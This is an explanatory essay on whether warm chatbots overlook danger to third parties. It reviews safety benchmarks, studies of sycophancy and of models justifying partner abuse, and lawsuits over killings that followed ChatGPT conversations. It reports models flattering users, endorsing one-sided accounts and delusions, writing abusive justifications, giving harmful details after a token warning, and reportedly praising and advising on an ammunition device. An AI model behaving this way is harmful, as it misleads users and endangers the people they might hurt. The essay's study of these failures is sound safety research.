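Most replies were good, and the few bad ones came from Grok and Llama. When one user asked how to cause ringing in someone's ears, Llama advised against harming anyone, then described ways to do it. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues saw the same pattern in many of Grok's replies. They call it an "illusion of empathy" because the user may mistake the opening caution for real concern. A test that checks only whether a reply acknowledges the risk might pass such a reply, even though the rest of it increases the danger.

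The five models rank in the same order for violent thoughts as for suicidal thoughts. This is a small reason to treat the much larger research on suicidal users as a rough guide to how models respond to danger to others. However, a single model judged both sets of replies, and a preference for one model's style could have produced the matching rankings.

The top two models differed in tone. GPT-5-nano, which scored highest, sometimes opened with "I'm really glad you reached out". DeepSeek, a close second, gave replies that the researchers describe as formal and "emotionally muted". These descriptions cover every kind of crisis, not only violent thoughts, but they suggest that warm and cool models can both respond well. Because the scores combine warmth and safety, they cannot be used to tell whether there is a trade-off between them. A reply that sounded cold could get the same score as one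 that failed to ask who was at risk.

The violent-thoughts category also mixes two kinds of user. Some want to hurt somebody, while others are frightened by unwanted thoughts of violence, which may come from anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. A frightened user may need support more than a warning about other people. With only 21 messages, a model's average could depend largely on how many came from each kind of user.

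### Scoring support and risk separately

Newer tests score support and the handling of risk separately, so they can show whether a model is good at one and bad at the other. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) had a model play 100 personas, most of them at some risk of suicide, in conversations with chatbots from four leading companies. A judging model then answered up to 35 short questions about each conversation. It separately rated whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked questions to confirm it, guided the user to human help, stayed supportive and respected the limits of AI.

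Clinicians applied the same five criteria in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), and Belli and colleagues report that the judging model agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. They present the scores side by side but don't test whether support falls as risk handling improves. All the at-risk personas are a danger to themselves, and the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) mentions harm to others only as a possible subject for later versions.

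*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test. It evaluated 125 configurations (a model with a particular system prompt and reasoning setting) of 33 models from 14 providers. Each configuration talked with the same 200 simulated people, played by GPT-4o, in conversations of up to 20 turns. Their problems included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, sometimes all at once, though 40 of the 200 faced none of these dangers. The researchers based the cases partly on accounts from people who had lived through such problems. GPT-4o also scored the conversations, matching the clinicians' consensus on 94 per cent of items in 151 transcripts.

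| Dimension (0 to 100) | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive conversation | 99.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Recognising and interpreting risk | 99.8 | 77.0 | 100 |
| Exploring risk | 79.9 | 22.1 | 93.1 |

Nearly every configuration gave supportive responses that recognised the danger. The quality of their questions about it varied far more, for example questions about how immediate it was, what made it worse and what protection the person had. Even the least supportive configuration scored 87 for support, so responses could be supportive with careful questions or with hardly any.

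It is hard to tell whether support and exploring risk rise together, because the support scores barely vary. The average configuration lost only 0.23 points out of 100, and one configuration accounts for more than two-fifths of all the points lost, so a correlation would mostly reflect that configuration. Vowels and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between the overall score and a combined score for recognising and exploring risk. But the overall score includes both of those measures, so the two scores would tend to rise together anyway.

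Because the support scores are nearly perfect, K-Bench also cannot distinguish an adequately kind model from one as effusive as those in the Oxford experiment. It therefore shows that a model can give basic support and assess risk well, but not what happens when a developer keeps adding warmth.

#### Whose danger the domestic violence cases describe

Domestic violence had the lowest average score of the four dangers, 88.9, although suicide and substance misuse were less than a point higher. The users in the domestic violence cases appear to be victims. Vowels and colleagues started from accounts by people with experience of partner violence, and their scoring instructions treat coping as a "safety or survival strategy". Their definition of imminent risk includes danger to "others", but they do not describe any user who is violent towards a partner.

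The researchers keep the conversations private to stop developers from training models on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking whether any user poses the danger. This matters because believing a frightened woman and helping her plan for her safety protects her, but believing the man she fears might put her in more danger.

#### What a warm system prompt changed

K-Bench also comes closest of these studies to an experiment on warmth. In 61 paired comparisons, it tested the same model with the same reasoning setting under two system prompts. One asked the model to be "a helpful assistant". The other, a therapeutic prompt, described a warm source of emotional support that listens before making suggestions and lets the user lead.

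The therapeutic prompt raised the combined risk score in 24 pairs and lowered it in 37. The score rose by 0.11 points on average, but only because one small model, IBM's Granite 4.0 H Micro, went from 52 to 70. Without that model, the score fell by about 0.2 points on average. Both changes are tiny on a 100-point scale, and the split between rises and falls could be chance, especially since many pairs involve the same models.

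Some models changed more than the average suggests. Claude Haiku 4.5 with no extra reasoning rose from 87 to 93. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super fell from 89 to 83 at its default setting, and GPT-5.5 fell from 96 to 94. The largest gains were mostly in weaker configurations, perhaps because the prompt added guidance that was unnecessary for stronger ones.

Warmth may not explain even these changes. The therapeutic prompt did not authorise models to screen for risk on their own initiative, and it instructed them to ask brief, focused questions. Both could lower the score for exploring risk, regardless of tone. The prompt also instructed models to respond to immediate danger with professional, crisis or emergency support, which could raise the score. Vowels and colleagues do not separately report the prompt's effect on the score for supportive conversation, which had almost no room to rise.

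The result is still evidence against the strong claim that a warm manner always makes models inattentive to danger. If it did, a prompt that asked for warmth and let the user lead should have lowered the risk scores more clearly. But a prompt is a weaker intervention than training, as the Oxford team found with factual errors. The danger in K-Bench is also mostly to the user, so concern for the user would itself lead a model to ask about it.

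Higher reasoning settings did not help either. They lowered the combined risk score in 21 of 30 comparisons, and the average change was a drop of about 0.6 points. This makes sense if most models had already recognised the danger but asked too few questions about it.

### Supportive replies that feed the harm

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIM-VAIL, a test for harm that builds up over many replies, each of which looks supportive by itself. Three psychiatrists wrote 30 profiles of vulnerable users, each combining one of five conditions, such as depression or mania, with one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played these users in 810 conversations with nine chatbots and tried to draw out unsafe replies.

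Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation on 13 measures, only one of which was specifically about endorsing harm to others. Twenty-seven doctors also rated a sample of individual exchanges. The doctors agreed only moderately with a judging model, but they agreed slightly less with each other. The profiles ruled out direct requests for instructions on violence, so any endorsement of harm to others could only arise in a conversation about something else.

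The researchers looked for groups of scores that rose and fell together. The main pattern, which accounted for 62 per cent of the variation, ran from good therapeutic quality at one end to sycophancy, reinforced beliefs and help with risky actions at the other. Conversations with good therapeutic quality therefore tended to be safe as well. This is evidence against a general trade-off between support and safety, although therapeutic quality is much broader than warmth and can include saying unwelcome things.

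A weaker pattern, accounting for 9 per cent of the variation, separated dependence on the chatbot, avoidance and too much reassurance from stigma and overt harm to others. Among conversations that went about equally badly, the ones that failed by soothing the user therefore tended not to be the ones that endorsed harm to someone else. Soothing failures were more common with users who had depression or insecure attachment, and overt failures were more common with users who had mania or psychosis.

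This is only partly good news for the father. His daughter's assistant would be unlikely to tell her to hurt him, but it would fail by reassuring her about the lock. SIM-VAIL would probably score that only as a risk to her, through avoidance or false reassurance, and not as a risk to him.

Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that making a chatbot more empathetic might reduce its help with harmful acts but increase users' emotional dependence on it. This differs from the worry about the father, because here empathy would make the chatbot less likely to assist with harm.

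The researchers tested whether one better reply could improve the rest of a conversation. Concerning behaviour generally increased as conversations went on. When they replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, its later replies also became safer. The difference lasted for the five turns they measured, but it averaged only about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. If the same holds when the danger is to someone else, an assistant that mentioned the fire risk on the first night might be slightly less likely to endorse the lock later.

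#### The assistant as enabler

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) classifies the part an AI counsellor plays in causing harm. It uses two criteria, whether the AI or the user set the conversation on a harmful course and whether the AI contributes directly or indirectly, to define four roles: perpetrator, instigator, facilitator and enabler. An enabler leaves a user's harmful belief or plan unchallenged.

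In one example, a client says that overdosing isn't really dangerous. The counsellor observes that the client does not seem too concerned and asks why. The reply sounds attentive but doesn't correct a dangerous belief. An assistant that replied warmly to the daughter but missed the danger would also be an enabler.

Enabling is hard to recognise, even for people looking for it. Lee and colleagues divided harm into seven categories, such as blaming and false statements, and combined each with the four roles. The three combinations on which human annotators agreed least all involved enablers. A company that asks people to rate replies might therefore fail to penalise enabling, because many raters would see only a kind, reasonable answer.

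The test was designed to make models fail. GPT-4o-mini played the clients and judged the conversations, and when a model did not fail, it revised the client's approach and tried again. First attempts produced a clinically significant failure in 53 to 87 per cent of cases across eight models. After up to five rounds of revision, the failure rate was at least 91 per cent for every model. These rates show how models respond to persistent pressure, not how often ordinary users receive harmful replies.

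Misunderstanding does not seem to explain most of the failures. Seven of the eight models scored at least 94 per cent on a measure of how well they understood the client and responded appropriately to the situation. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models understood the clients but failed to challenge them. This looks more like a high threshold than low sensitivity, though a model can understand what a client means without recognising the danger in it.

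## Danger inside couples and families, told from one side

The daughter's message makes clear who is in danger, since her father is behind the door she locked. Messages about a partner are often harder to read because the assistant may not be able to tell which partner is at risk.

A user might write, "My wife is turning everyone against me, and I'm scared of losing my kids." This could come from a man whose wife threatens him and cuts him off from his friends, or from a man who hits his wife and has just learned that she told her sister. Both may be sincere. Siding with the user would protect the first man but endanger the second man's wife, while suspicion would protect her but leave the first man without support. Professionals who work with violent partners also risk colluding with them, but an assistant has only the user's account. In ELEPHANT's two-sided test, some models told both parties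 to a quarrel that they were not at fault.

The evidence is again indirect, because none of it comes from warmth training. It shows how replies change with the relationship, the language, the wording and the user's gender.

### What Claude did with one side of the story

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. About 12 per cent were about relationships. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 25 per cent of those, compared with 9 per cent of all the conversations. Often Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had only the user's word. Anthropic gives the example of agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user.

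Users also pushed back on Claude more often in conversations about relationships (21 per cent) than on any other subject. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where users pushed back and 9 per cent where they didn't. Anthropic thinks this happens because Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic, and pushback after a one-sided account makes it harder to stay neutral. The company that trains the model thus comes close to blaming warmth, but it offered this explanation after the fact and did not test it by training a less empathetic Claude.

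Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems in which users pushed back in similar ways. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not attribute the whole improvement to the new training. The grader measured only sycophancy, not whether anyone in the conversation was in danger.

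### A partner or a stranger

In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, a preprint from the University of Barcelona, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) tested how six AI systems respond to users who openly describe abusing someone. They asked each system to write a short message, in the user's voice, justifying digital abuse of a woman, ranging from monitoring her to threatening her. The researchers varied her relationship to the user, whether she had ever consented and how firmly she had resisted, which gave 320 situations. They worded each situation five ways and sent all 1,600 requests to every system in December 2025.

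| System | Refused | Complied with a warning | Complied without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 0.4% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9% | 0.8% | 98.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.1% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

Four of the six systems complied almost every time, so the relationship could make no difference to their compliance. In 300 matched pairs of requests, the researchers changed only the words for the woman, for instance from "my wife" or "my partner" to "a stranger" or "a woman I just met". Of the other two systems, ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often when she was a partner, and Claude 10.8 times as often.

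These ratios do not show how often abusive users get what they want, because the researchers drew the pairs mainly from the kinds of request that had already succeeded. Across the full set of 1,600, ChatGPT complied with 15 per cent of requests about a wife or live-in partner and 3 per cent of those about a stranger, while Claude complied with 9 per cent and 0.3 per cent. Both complied with about 2 per cent of requests about former partners, so the leniency mostly applied to couples who were still together.

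The rates also depend on what counts as compliance. Lyu and colleagues included replies that supplied the justification along with a warning. Counting only replies without a warning lowers ChatGPT's overall rate from 8.9 to 4.6 per cent and Claude's from 3.4 to 0.7 per cent (11 replies). The researchers report that the pattern holds under the stricter count, but they do not recalculate the two ratios.

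There is a good case for the broader count. Claude's replies with warnings typically first called the behaviour wrong, then described it as openness or care between partners, and ended with the message the user wanted.

The four permissive systems could refuse. When the researchers put a paragraph about European law on violence against women before each request, the six systems together refused 1,918 of 1,920. That suggests the permissive systems could recognise abuse but had a high threshold for refusing. However, the paragraph strongly hinted at the right answer, and the study included no harmless requests to check for false alarms. Criticising a reply afterwards helped less. Every system replied that it had written something harmful, but at least 96 per cent of the same requests worked again in a new conversation.

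The study varied the intimacy of the relationship, not the warmth of the model. It shows that a word like "wife" can change how a model treats the same abuse, perhaps because models learn from text in which such words appear alongside reconciliation and legitimate concern. Whether warmth training would strengthen the effect is unknown. The researchers tested only couples, dates, acquaintances and strangers, so the results don't show whether "my dad" has the same effect as "my wife".

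### When the user defends the person controlling her

*Same violence, different answer* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), by the same three researchers, also studies the other side of such a relationship. The user is a woman whose boyfriend wants to see her location. She refused, he was hurt, and she now thinks it was all her fault. She asks for help with a letter that apologises and promises to do as he says. In this case the user is the one in danger, and the assistant would harm her by helping with the letter.

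The researchers wrote eight versions of her message, put each into nine languages and sent every one to seven systems seven times, collecting 3,528 replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five wrote it in 30 per cent of their English replies, 64 per cent of their Hindi ones and 80 per cent of their Chinese ones. DeepSeek's model declined 84 per cent of the English requests and 2 per cent of the Chinese ones, so a model that passes a safety test in English may fail the same test in another language.

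Lyu and colleagues separately scored whether each reply described the boyfriend's behaviour as control, told the woman she was not at fault and treated the decision as hers. A reply that did all three scored 3. Llama 4 Maverick declined to write the letter 82 per cent of the time but averaged only 0.76. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 2.36, yet it wrote a letter agreeing to the tracking in 88 per cent of its replies. One of these recognised the danger, telling her that the boyfriend's argument was "a form of manipulation", but still drafted a letter in which she switched on location sharing.

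The boyfriend's excuse also affected how often the five systems declined. They declined 45 per cent of the time when he spoke only of love and 67 per cent when he said he wanted to keep her safe. When he presented himself as the injured party, saying an ex had cheated on him, the rate was again 45 per cent.

When the woman added that he couldn't eat or sleep, the systems declined more often, 56 per cent of the time compared with 48. This is the opposite of what a simple theory of sympathy would predict. But she also said that his distress scared her, and the systems may have been responding to her fear.

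Refusing to write the letter may be wrong in some cases. She is an adult, and a curt refusal may leave her to write it alone. If her boyfriend is violent, sending no apology could also be dangerous, and an assistant can't tell from her message whether he is. The researchers allowed for some of this by counting a reply as declining if it postponed the decision or drafted a different letter that maintained her refusal.

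Together, the two Barcelona studies complicate the advice not to take the user's side. The abusive user and the frightened one both give accounts that favour the man. To protect the woman in the second study, an assistant has to believe what she reports but doubt her conclusion that she is to blame. In both studies, the useful fact is that a man wants to watch a woman who has said no. An assistant that looks at who is restricting whom is more likely to get both cases right than one that decides how far to trust the user.

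### How the story is told

Most users are less explicit, and the assistant may then respond to how they tell the story. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 300 romantic problems from social media in eight ways. They used four grammatical forms (a statement, a conditional, a question and a command), each in an open version and a version that assumed the user was right. A jealous user might ask "Should I stop feeling this way?" or say "I don't have to stop feeling this way, right?" The researchers sent all 2,400 messages to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, then asked "Are you sure?"

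Grammar made no consistent difference. Users who assumed they were right got slightly different first replies, and the gap grew after the follow-up, but its size and even its direction depended on who scored the replies. By the researchers' own scoring, GPT-5 Mini's second replies accepted the user's framing 60 to 81 per cent of the time for the open versions and 93 to 99 per cent for the others. The automated judge that the researchers considered most reliable on framing scored the same replies at 66 to 71 per cent for the open versions and 53 to 65 per cent for the others.

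Another result is easier to interpret, though it relies only on human scores. GPT-5 Mini challenged the user in 17 to 31 per cent of first replies, depending on the wording, and in 12 to 25 per cent after "Are you sure?" Gemini did so in 28 to 38 per cent both times. Choi and colleagues limited replies to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, which left little room for the partner's point of view. They also kept the same narrator throughout, so neither model was given the partner's account.

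When users plainly describe their own misconduct, models often blame them, but they blame men more than women. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 accounts in which the narrator had done something controlling, coercive or unfair, and gave ten models two versions of each, one with a male narrator and one with a female narrator. In the stories about couples, the models put the full blame on male narrators about 83 per cent of the time and on female narrators about 60 per cent. In stories about colleagues and strangers, the average gap was only 6 points.

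These accounts stated the misconduct, and the man and the woman had done the same thing, so gender was not needed as a clue. It might be a reasonable clue when an account leaves it unclear who is frightened of whom. A model that goes easier on women would protect a woman's partner less well than a man's. If the habit extends to other relatives, the model would also go easier on a daughter who locks a door than on a son who does the same.

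### Accusing people who aren't there

If a developer made an assistant more suspicious of everyone, it would also suspect innocent third parties. Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) came across this error in *HelpBench* while testing advice on privacy, safety and security. They rewrote 450 questions from Reddit, had experts write a marking scheme for each one, and collected five answers to each from 18 models. The average score was 82 per cent, but 14 per cent of answers scored below 65.

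Some of the weak answers "assigned malicious intent to third parties without evidence". One called a divorce "contentious" when the user had asked only about security. Another described a login as "incredibly alarming" without mentioning that a family might share the account. When a user asked why somebody had blocked them, some models guessed at that person's motives. A user who believes such an answer might accuse a husband of spying when he had only logged in to pay a bill. Meiklejohn and colleagues do not report how often models gave such answers or what users did next.

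Sympathetic language can also amount to an accusation. Asked a neutral question about a hypothetical case of harassment, most models used words such as "frustrating", "exhausting" or "absolutely horrifying and traumatic", though the user had expressed none of these feelings. Telling people that they must be horrified implies that somebody did something horrifying. Warmth training that rewards validating language might make this more common, but the study did not test that.

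The same models also made the opposite mistake and underestimated danger. Asked about stalking, some dismissed possible location tracking as mere intimidation. Most explained how to remove spyware without mentioning that its sudden disappearance can provoke an abuser to violence. If a single model makes both mistakes, it is poor at telling dangerous situations from safe ones, and changing how readily it warns of danger would not fix that.

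### One message, two marriages

Suppose the worried husband writes at greater length: "My wife has turned her sister against me. She's opened a bank account I can't see, and she says she'll take the kids if I don't calm down. I'm walking on eggshells in my own house. Help me write something that makes her see what she's doing to me." Every detail could come from a man whose wife is mistreating him, or from a man whose wife is afraid of him and preparing to leave.

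| What he reports | If she is controlling him | If he is controlling her |
|---|---|---|
| Her sister has turned against him | She is isolating him | She has told someone that she is afraid |
| She has a private bank account | She is taking over the couple's money | She is saving so that she can leave |
| She says she'll take the children | She is using them to silence him | She wants to get them away from his temper |
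| He is walking on eggshells | He fears what she will do | He resents having to restrain himself |
| He wants help with a message | He wants her to stop | He wants her to give up her plan |

It may also be an ordinary unhappy marriage in which neither of them is dangerous.

A sycophantic assistant would call his wife's hidden bank account financial abuse and write the message to her. If he is the violent one, she would receive a polished accusation just as she was preparing to leave. A suspicious assistant might tell him that women who hide money are usually afraid of their husbands. If he is the victim, he has probably heard something similar from her, and he may not ask for help again.

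A warm reply could begin, "That sounds lonely, and it must be frightening to think you could lose your children. I'd like to understand more before we write to her." This validates his fear without endorsing his view of his wife. The assistant could then ask a question or two at a time, starting with the most urgent:

- "Is everyone safe tonight, including the children?" An emergency changes what the assistant should do, whoever is to blame.
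- "What had just happened when she told you to calm down?" This asks for events instead of a verdict. "I'd asked where my car keys were" and "I'd only punched the wall" point in different directions.
- "Has either of you ever hurt or threatened the other, or stopped the other from leaving?" The words "either of you" let him report violence by her or admit his own.
- "Are you ever afraid of her? Do you think she is ever afraid of you?" The second half brings his wife's point of view into the conversation, perhaps for the first time.
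- "Can each of you see friends and spend money without asking?" Control usually shows in who needs permission.
- "What do you hope she'll do when she reads it?" "Stop threatening me" is a different aim from "stay".

These questions would probably work better in a kind tone, since the parent in Forrester's interviews told empathetic social workers more. An assistant also needs less evidence to ask a question than to make an accusation. The bank account and the threat about the children are enough to justify asking, but nowhere near enough to justify telling him that he or his wife is an abuser.

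He may lie, or sincerely remember things in his own favour, so his answers may not show who is controlling whom. The assistant can still choose help that would be safe either way. It can give him the number of a domestic abuse helpline, suggest that he see a family lawyer about the children, and encourage him to leave the room when an argument starts to escalate. It should not help him trace the money, stop his wife from leaving or write the accusation. Waiting to send the accusation does him little harm if she is controlling him, and may protect her if he is the one in control.

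## Killings that followed conversations with chatbots

In a few cases, a person who had confided in a chatbot later killed other people, and the victims' families have sued the company that made it. Two involve ChatGPT. They are only indirect evidence about warmth training, because nobody can rerun the events with a less warm assistant. Much of the public information comes from people with a stake in the lawsuits, so the evidence that ChatGPT was warm or validating needs checking in each case.

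### A mother in Connecticut

In 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut, and then himself. Her estate is suing OpenAI. Edelson, the law firm that filed the case, describes it in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* as the first to accuse OpenAI of causing a homicide. The firm says that over months of conversations with Soelberg, ChatGPT "validated and amplified his paranoid delusions".

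This is an allegation by lawyers trying to win a case. If true, it is close to the failure that worries critics of warm assistants. Adams was a third party and could not correct anything her son told ChatGPT about her.

The lawyers seem to use "validated" to mean "endorsed" here, since delusions are beliefs. A reply in a flat, matter-of-fact tone could have endorsed Soelberg's suspicions just as well as an affectionate reply could.

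The full conversations might help to show what went wrong. If warmth was responsible, ChatGPT should have agreed with Soelberg most readily when he was upset. If it simply took his side, it would have treated his account of his mother as fact even when he was calm and asked a practical question. The dates of the conversations would also matter, because OpenAI withdrew an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. The allegation is plausible, since Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots' more overt failures occurred more often with simulated users who had mania or psychosis, but their simulations cannot show what ChatGPT wrote to Soelberg.

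### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

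Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system had flagged a ChatGPT account on which she had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account instead. Mother Jones (2026) notes that the company has confirmed these events.

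Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The government of British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

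#### The conversation and the company's review

ChatGPT could have responded badly to what Van Rootselaar wrote, and OpenAI could have mishandled the account after its system flagged it. Warmth training could have affected only the first, because it shapes the assistant's replies, not when managers call the police. The best-established failure in this case is the managers' decision, which they could also have made about a user of a very cold assistant.

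That decision resembles the Tarasoff case, in which a psychologist warned of a danger and a superior stopped any further action. OpenAI's system detected a possible danger and its staff discussed it. The company then banned one account but alerted nobody who could have protected the people at risk.

There is less evidence about the conversations. In November, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made as "super cute", and had later advised her on improving it. The Canadian Press notes that the magazine relied on unnamed sources. If the report is accurate, the praise is a clear example of an assistant being warm towards a user while missing the danger she posed. But the advice was probably more dangerous than the praise, and an assistant could have given it without any warmth.

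On 7 December, OpenAI told the court that the plaintiffs had quoted the ChatGPT conversations selectively, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

Both accounts could be true, because a model can refuse 1,800 requests and still grant others. Nobody can work out how often it complied without knowing how many requests Van Rootselaar made. The 500 recommendations suggest attention to her own troubles, but a reply can urge a user to see a therapist without mentioning the people she might hurt.

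OpenAI also said that, after a series of replies written under newer safety rules, Van Rootselaar complained about the updates and said she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. If that account is right, firmness has a drawback that most tests don't measure, because a user who leaves gets no more warnings from the assistant and the company can no longer see what she writes. A kinder refusal might have kept her using ChatGPT, but there is no way to know whether that would have helped anyone.

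#### What the court records may add

The lawsuits may produce more evidence. Families of the victims filed seven, and in September new plaintiffs, including school staff and students, began filing another 30 (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia sued later that month. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI has argued that any legal action belongs in British Columbia, not California (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

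On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the chat material sealed. She said a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The lawsuits therefore concern ChatGPT's replies as well as OpenAI's silence.

Corley told the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints and most of their supporting papers publicly on 8 December, with narrow redactions. The two sides still had to negotiate over the complete logs, according to Bot Mutiny. The complaints contain the exchanges that the plaintiffs' lawyers chose to quote, so only the complete logs could show whether the warmth of "super cute" was typical of ChatGPT's replies or a rare lapse among hundreds of refusals.

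### Should AI companies have a duty to warn?

Bot Mutiny reports that in its December filing, OpenAI denied having a therapist's duty to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person. Some legal scholars think AI companies should have a similar duty. Lior (2026) argues for a narrow version in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*.

The argument is that once a company's system has flagged a user and its staff have read the messages, the company may have information about a danger that nobody else has. Lior thinks a duty to report may be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because they owe their users much weaker confidentiality. Under such a duty, courts could ask whether a company acted reasonably on what it knew, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a defective product.

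Ryan Calo of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab wonders whether a therapist's obligation to warn should apply when someone uses a chatbot instead of a therapist, according to the lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also compared such conversations with therapy, but to suggest that similar confidentiality might cover them. If the law accepted only Altman's comparison, the conversations would be confidential, but OpenAI would not have a therapist's obligations to other people.

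#### False alarms

Predicting violence is hard even for trained clinicians, and Lior doubts that a company's developers or moderators have the expertise to do it. Violent language is common online, and most people who use it never attack anyone.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a company's 100 million users are planning to kill someone, and that its detection system correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags only one in every 1,000 other users. The system would still flag about 100,000 people who were planning nothing, or more than 1,100 for each real killer it caught. Human reviewers could clear many of them, but police would still go to the homes of some innocent people, such as crime novelists or people frightened by their own unwanted thoughts.

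The company may also not know whom to warn. Tatiana Tarasoff was easy to identify, but a user who writes about violence in general may not name or describe a victim. And telling the police may not prevent a killing, as the Tarasoff case showed.

#### Privacy and silence

A therapist has a limited number of patients, whereas an AI company may hold private conversations with millions of people about their health, relationships and legal problems. Lior warns that a broad duty could encourage companies to monitor users more closely and give governments access to what they find. It could also lead a company to stop monitoring so that it could deny knowing about a threat. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse, and would limit the duty mainly to conversations that automated systems have already flagged.

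Some people would also stop confiding, as Justice Clark argued about therapy patients in his dissent in Tarasoff. If the daughter thought her assistant might report her to social services, she might never mention the lock. The assistant would then be unable to warn her about the danger of fire, and her father would be no safer.

This objection is much stronger against reporting users than against warning them. A mistaken warning in a private chat briefly annoys the user, while a mistaken report can lead to a police visit or an investigation, so an assistant should need far less evidence to raise a danger with the user than a company needs to contact the police. "Credible and imminent" may be a defensible threshold for a police report, but it would be far too high for mentioning a locked door to the user.

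Lior's narrow duty would probably not help the father, whose safety depends on what the assistant says to his daughter. She has not threatened anyone, so a system that looks for violent intentions would have little reason to flag her message.

#### When the user is the one who dies

Lior also discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, a lawsuit filed in March 2026 by the father of Jonathan Gavalas. According to the complaint, Google's chatbot Gemini had something like a romantic relationship with Gavalas and encouraged him to kill himself so that they could be together. Google's systems allegedly flagged his account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it.

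Affection plays a larger part in this complaint than in the public allegations about Tumbler Ridge. But the person who died was Gavalas himself, so the case is more relevant to whether a warm chatbot can endanger its user than to whether it overlooks danger to other people. If the allegations are true, neither the chatbot nor the company's review protected him.

#### Changes since the shooting

In late February, OpenAI announced "immediate steps" in response to the Tumbler Ridge killings. Altman later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account. His apology concerned the company's review, not anything ChatGPT had written.

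In September, Sharma asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code to create a "clearer pathway" to holding people and companies accountable for what AI does, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). Michael Shapray, a Vancouver lawyer, suggested that a new law could cover recklessness and wilful blindness. Such a law would punish companies after serious failures, but it would not necessarily specify when their staff should report a flagged account.

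### What such cases can prove

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The Tumbler Ridge case proves that a company can flag a user, decide not to call the police and later learn that the user has killed people. If the full logs confirm the magazine's report, the case will also prove that an assistant outside a laboratory can warmly praise something dangerous to others.

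It is much harder to show that warmth caused the failure. Suppose 90 per cent of people use a warm assistant and warmth has no effect on violence. The table shows what might happen among 100 million hypothetical users.

| | Users | Users who kill someone |
|---|---|---|
| Warm assistant | 90 million | 9 |
| Cooler assistant | 10 million | 1 |

The rate of killings is one in 10 million in both groups, even though nine of the ten killers had a warm assistant. That count would look damning in a newspaper. A journalist who investigated only the killings could not calculate either rate, because they would see only the figures in the right-hand column.

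The missing cases include conversations that ended well. If an assistant persuades a jealous husband to hand his gun to a friend, there is no death and so no lawsuit. Official reviews of serious child protection cases have the same gap. Ten more lawsuits would be stronger evidence that the failure can recur, but they would not show how often it happens or whether warm assistants prevent more violence than they encourage.

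A verdict against OpenAI would not settle the matter either, because a court could find the company negligent for ignoring a flagged account, or for letting ChatGPT give dangerous advice, without deciding whether the assistant's tone contributed.

Complete logs would allow a better test, using real conversations instead of invented messages. Researchers could cut each log off at the point where the user revealed a danger, then compare the next replies from versions of one model that differed only in warmth training. This would show how warmth training changed the replies, but not whether a different reply would have prevented a killing.
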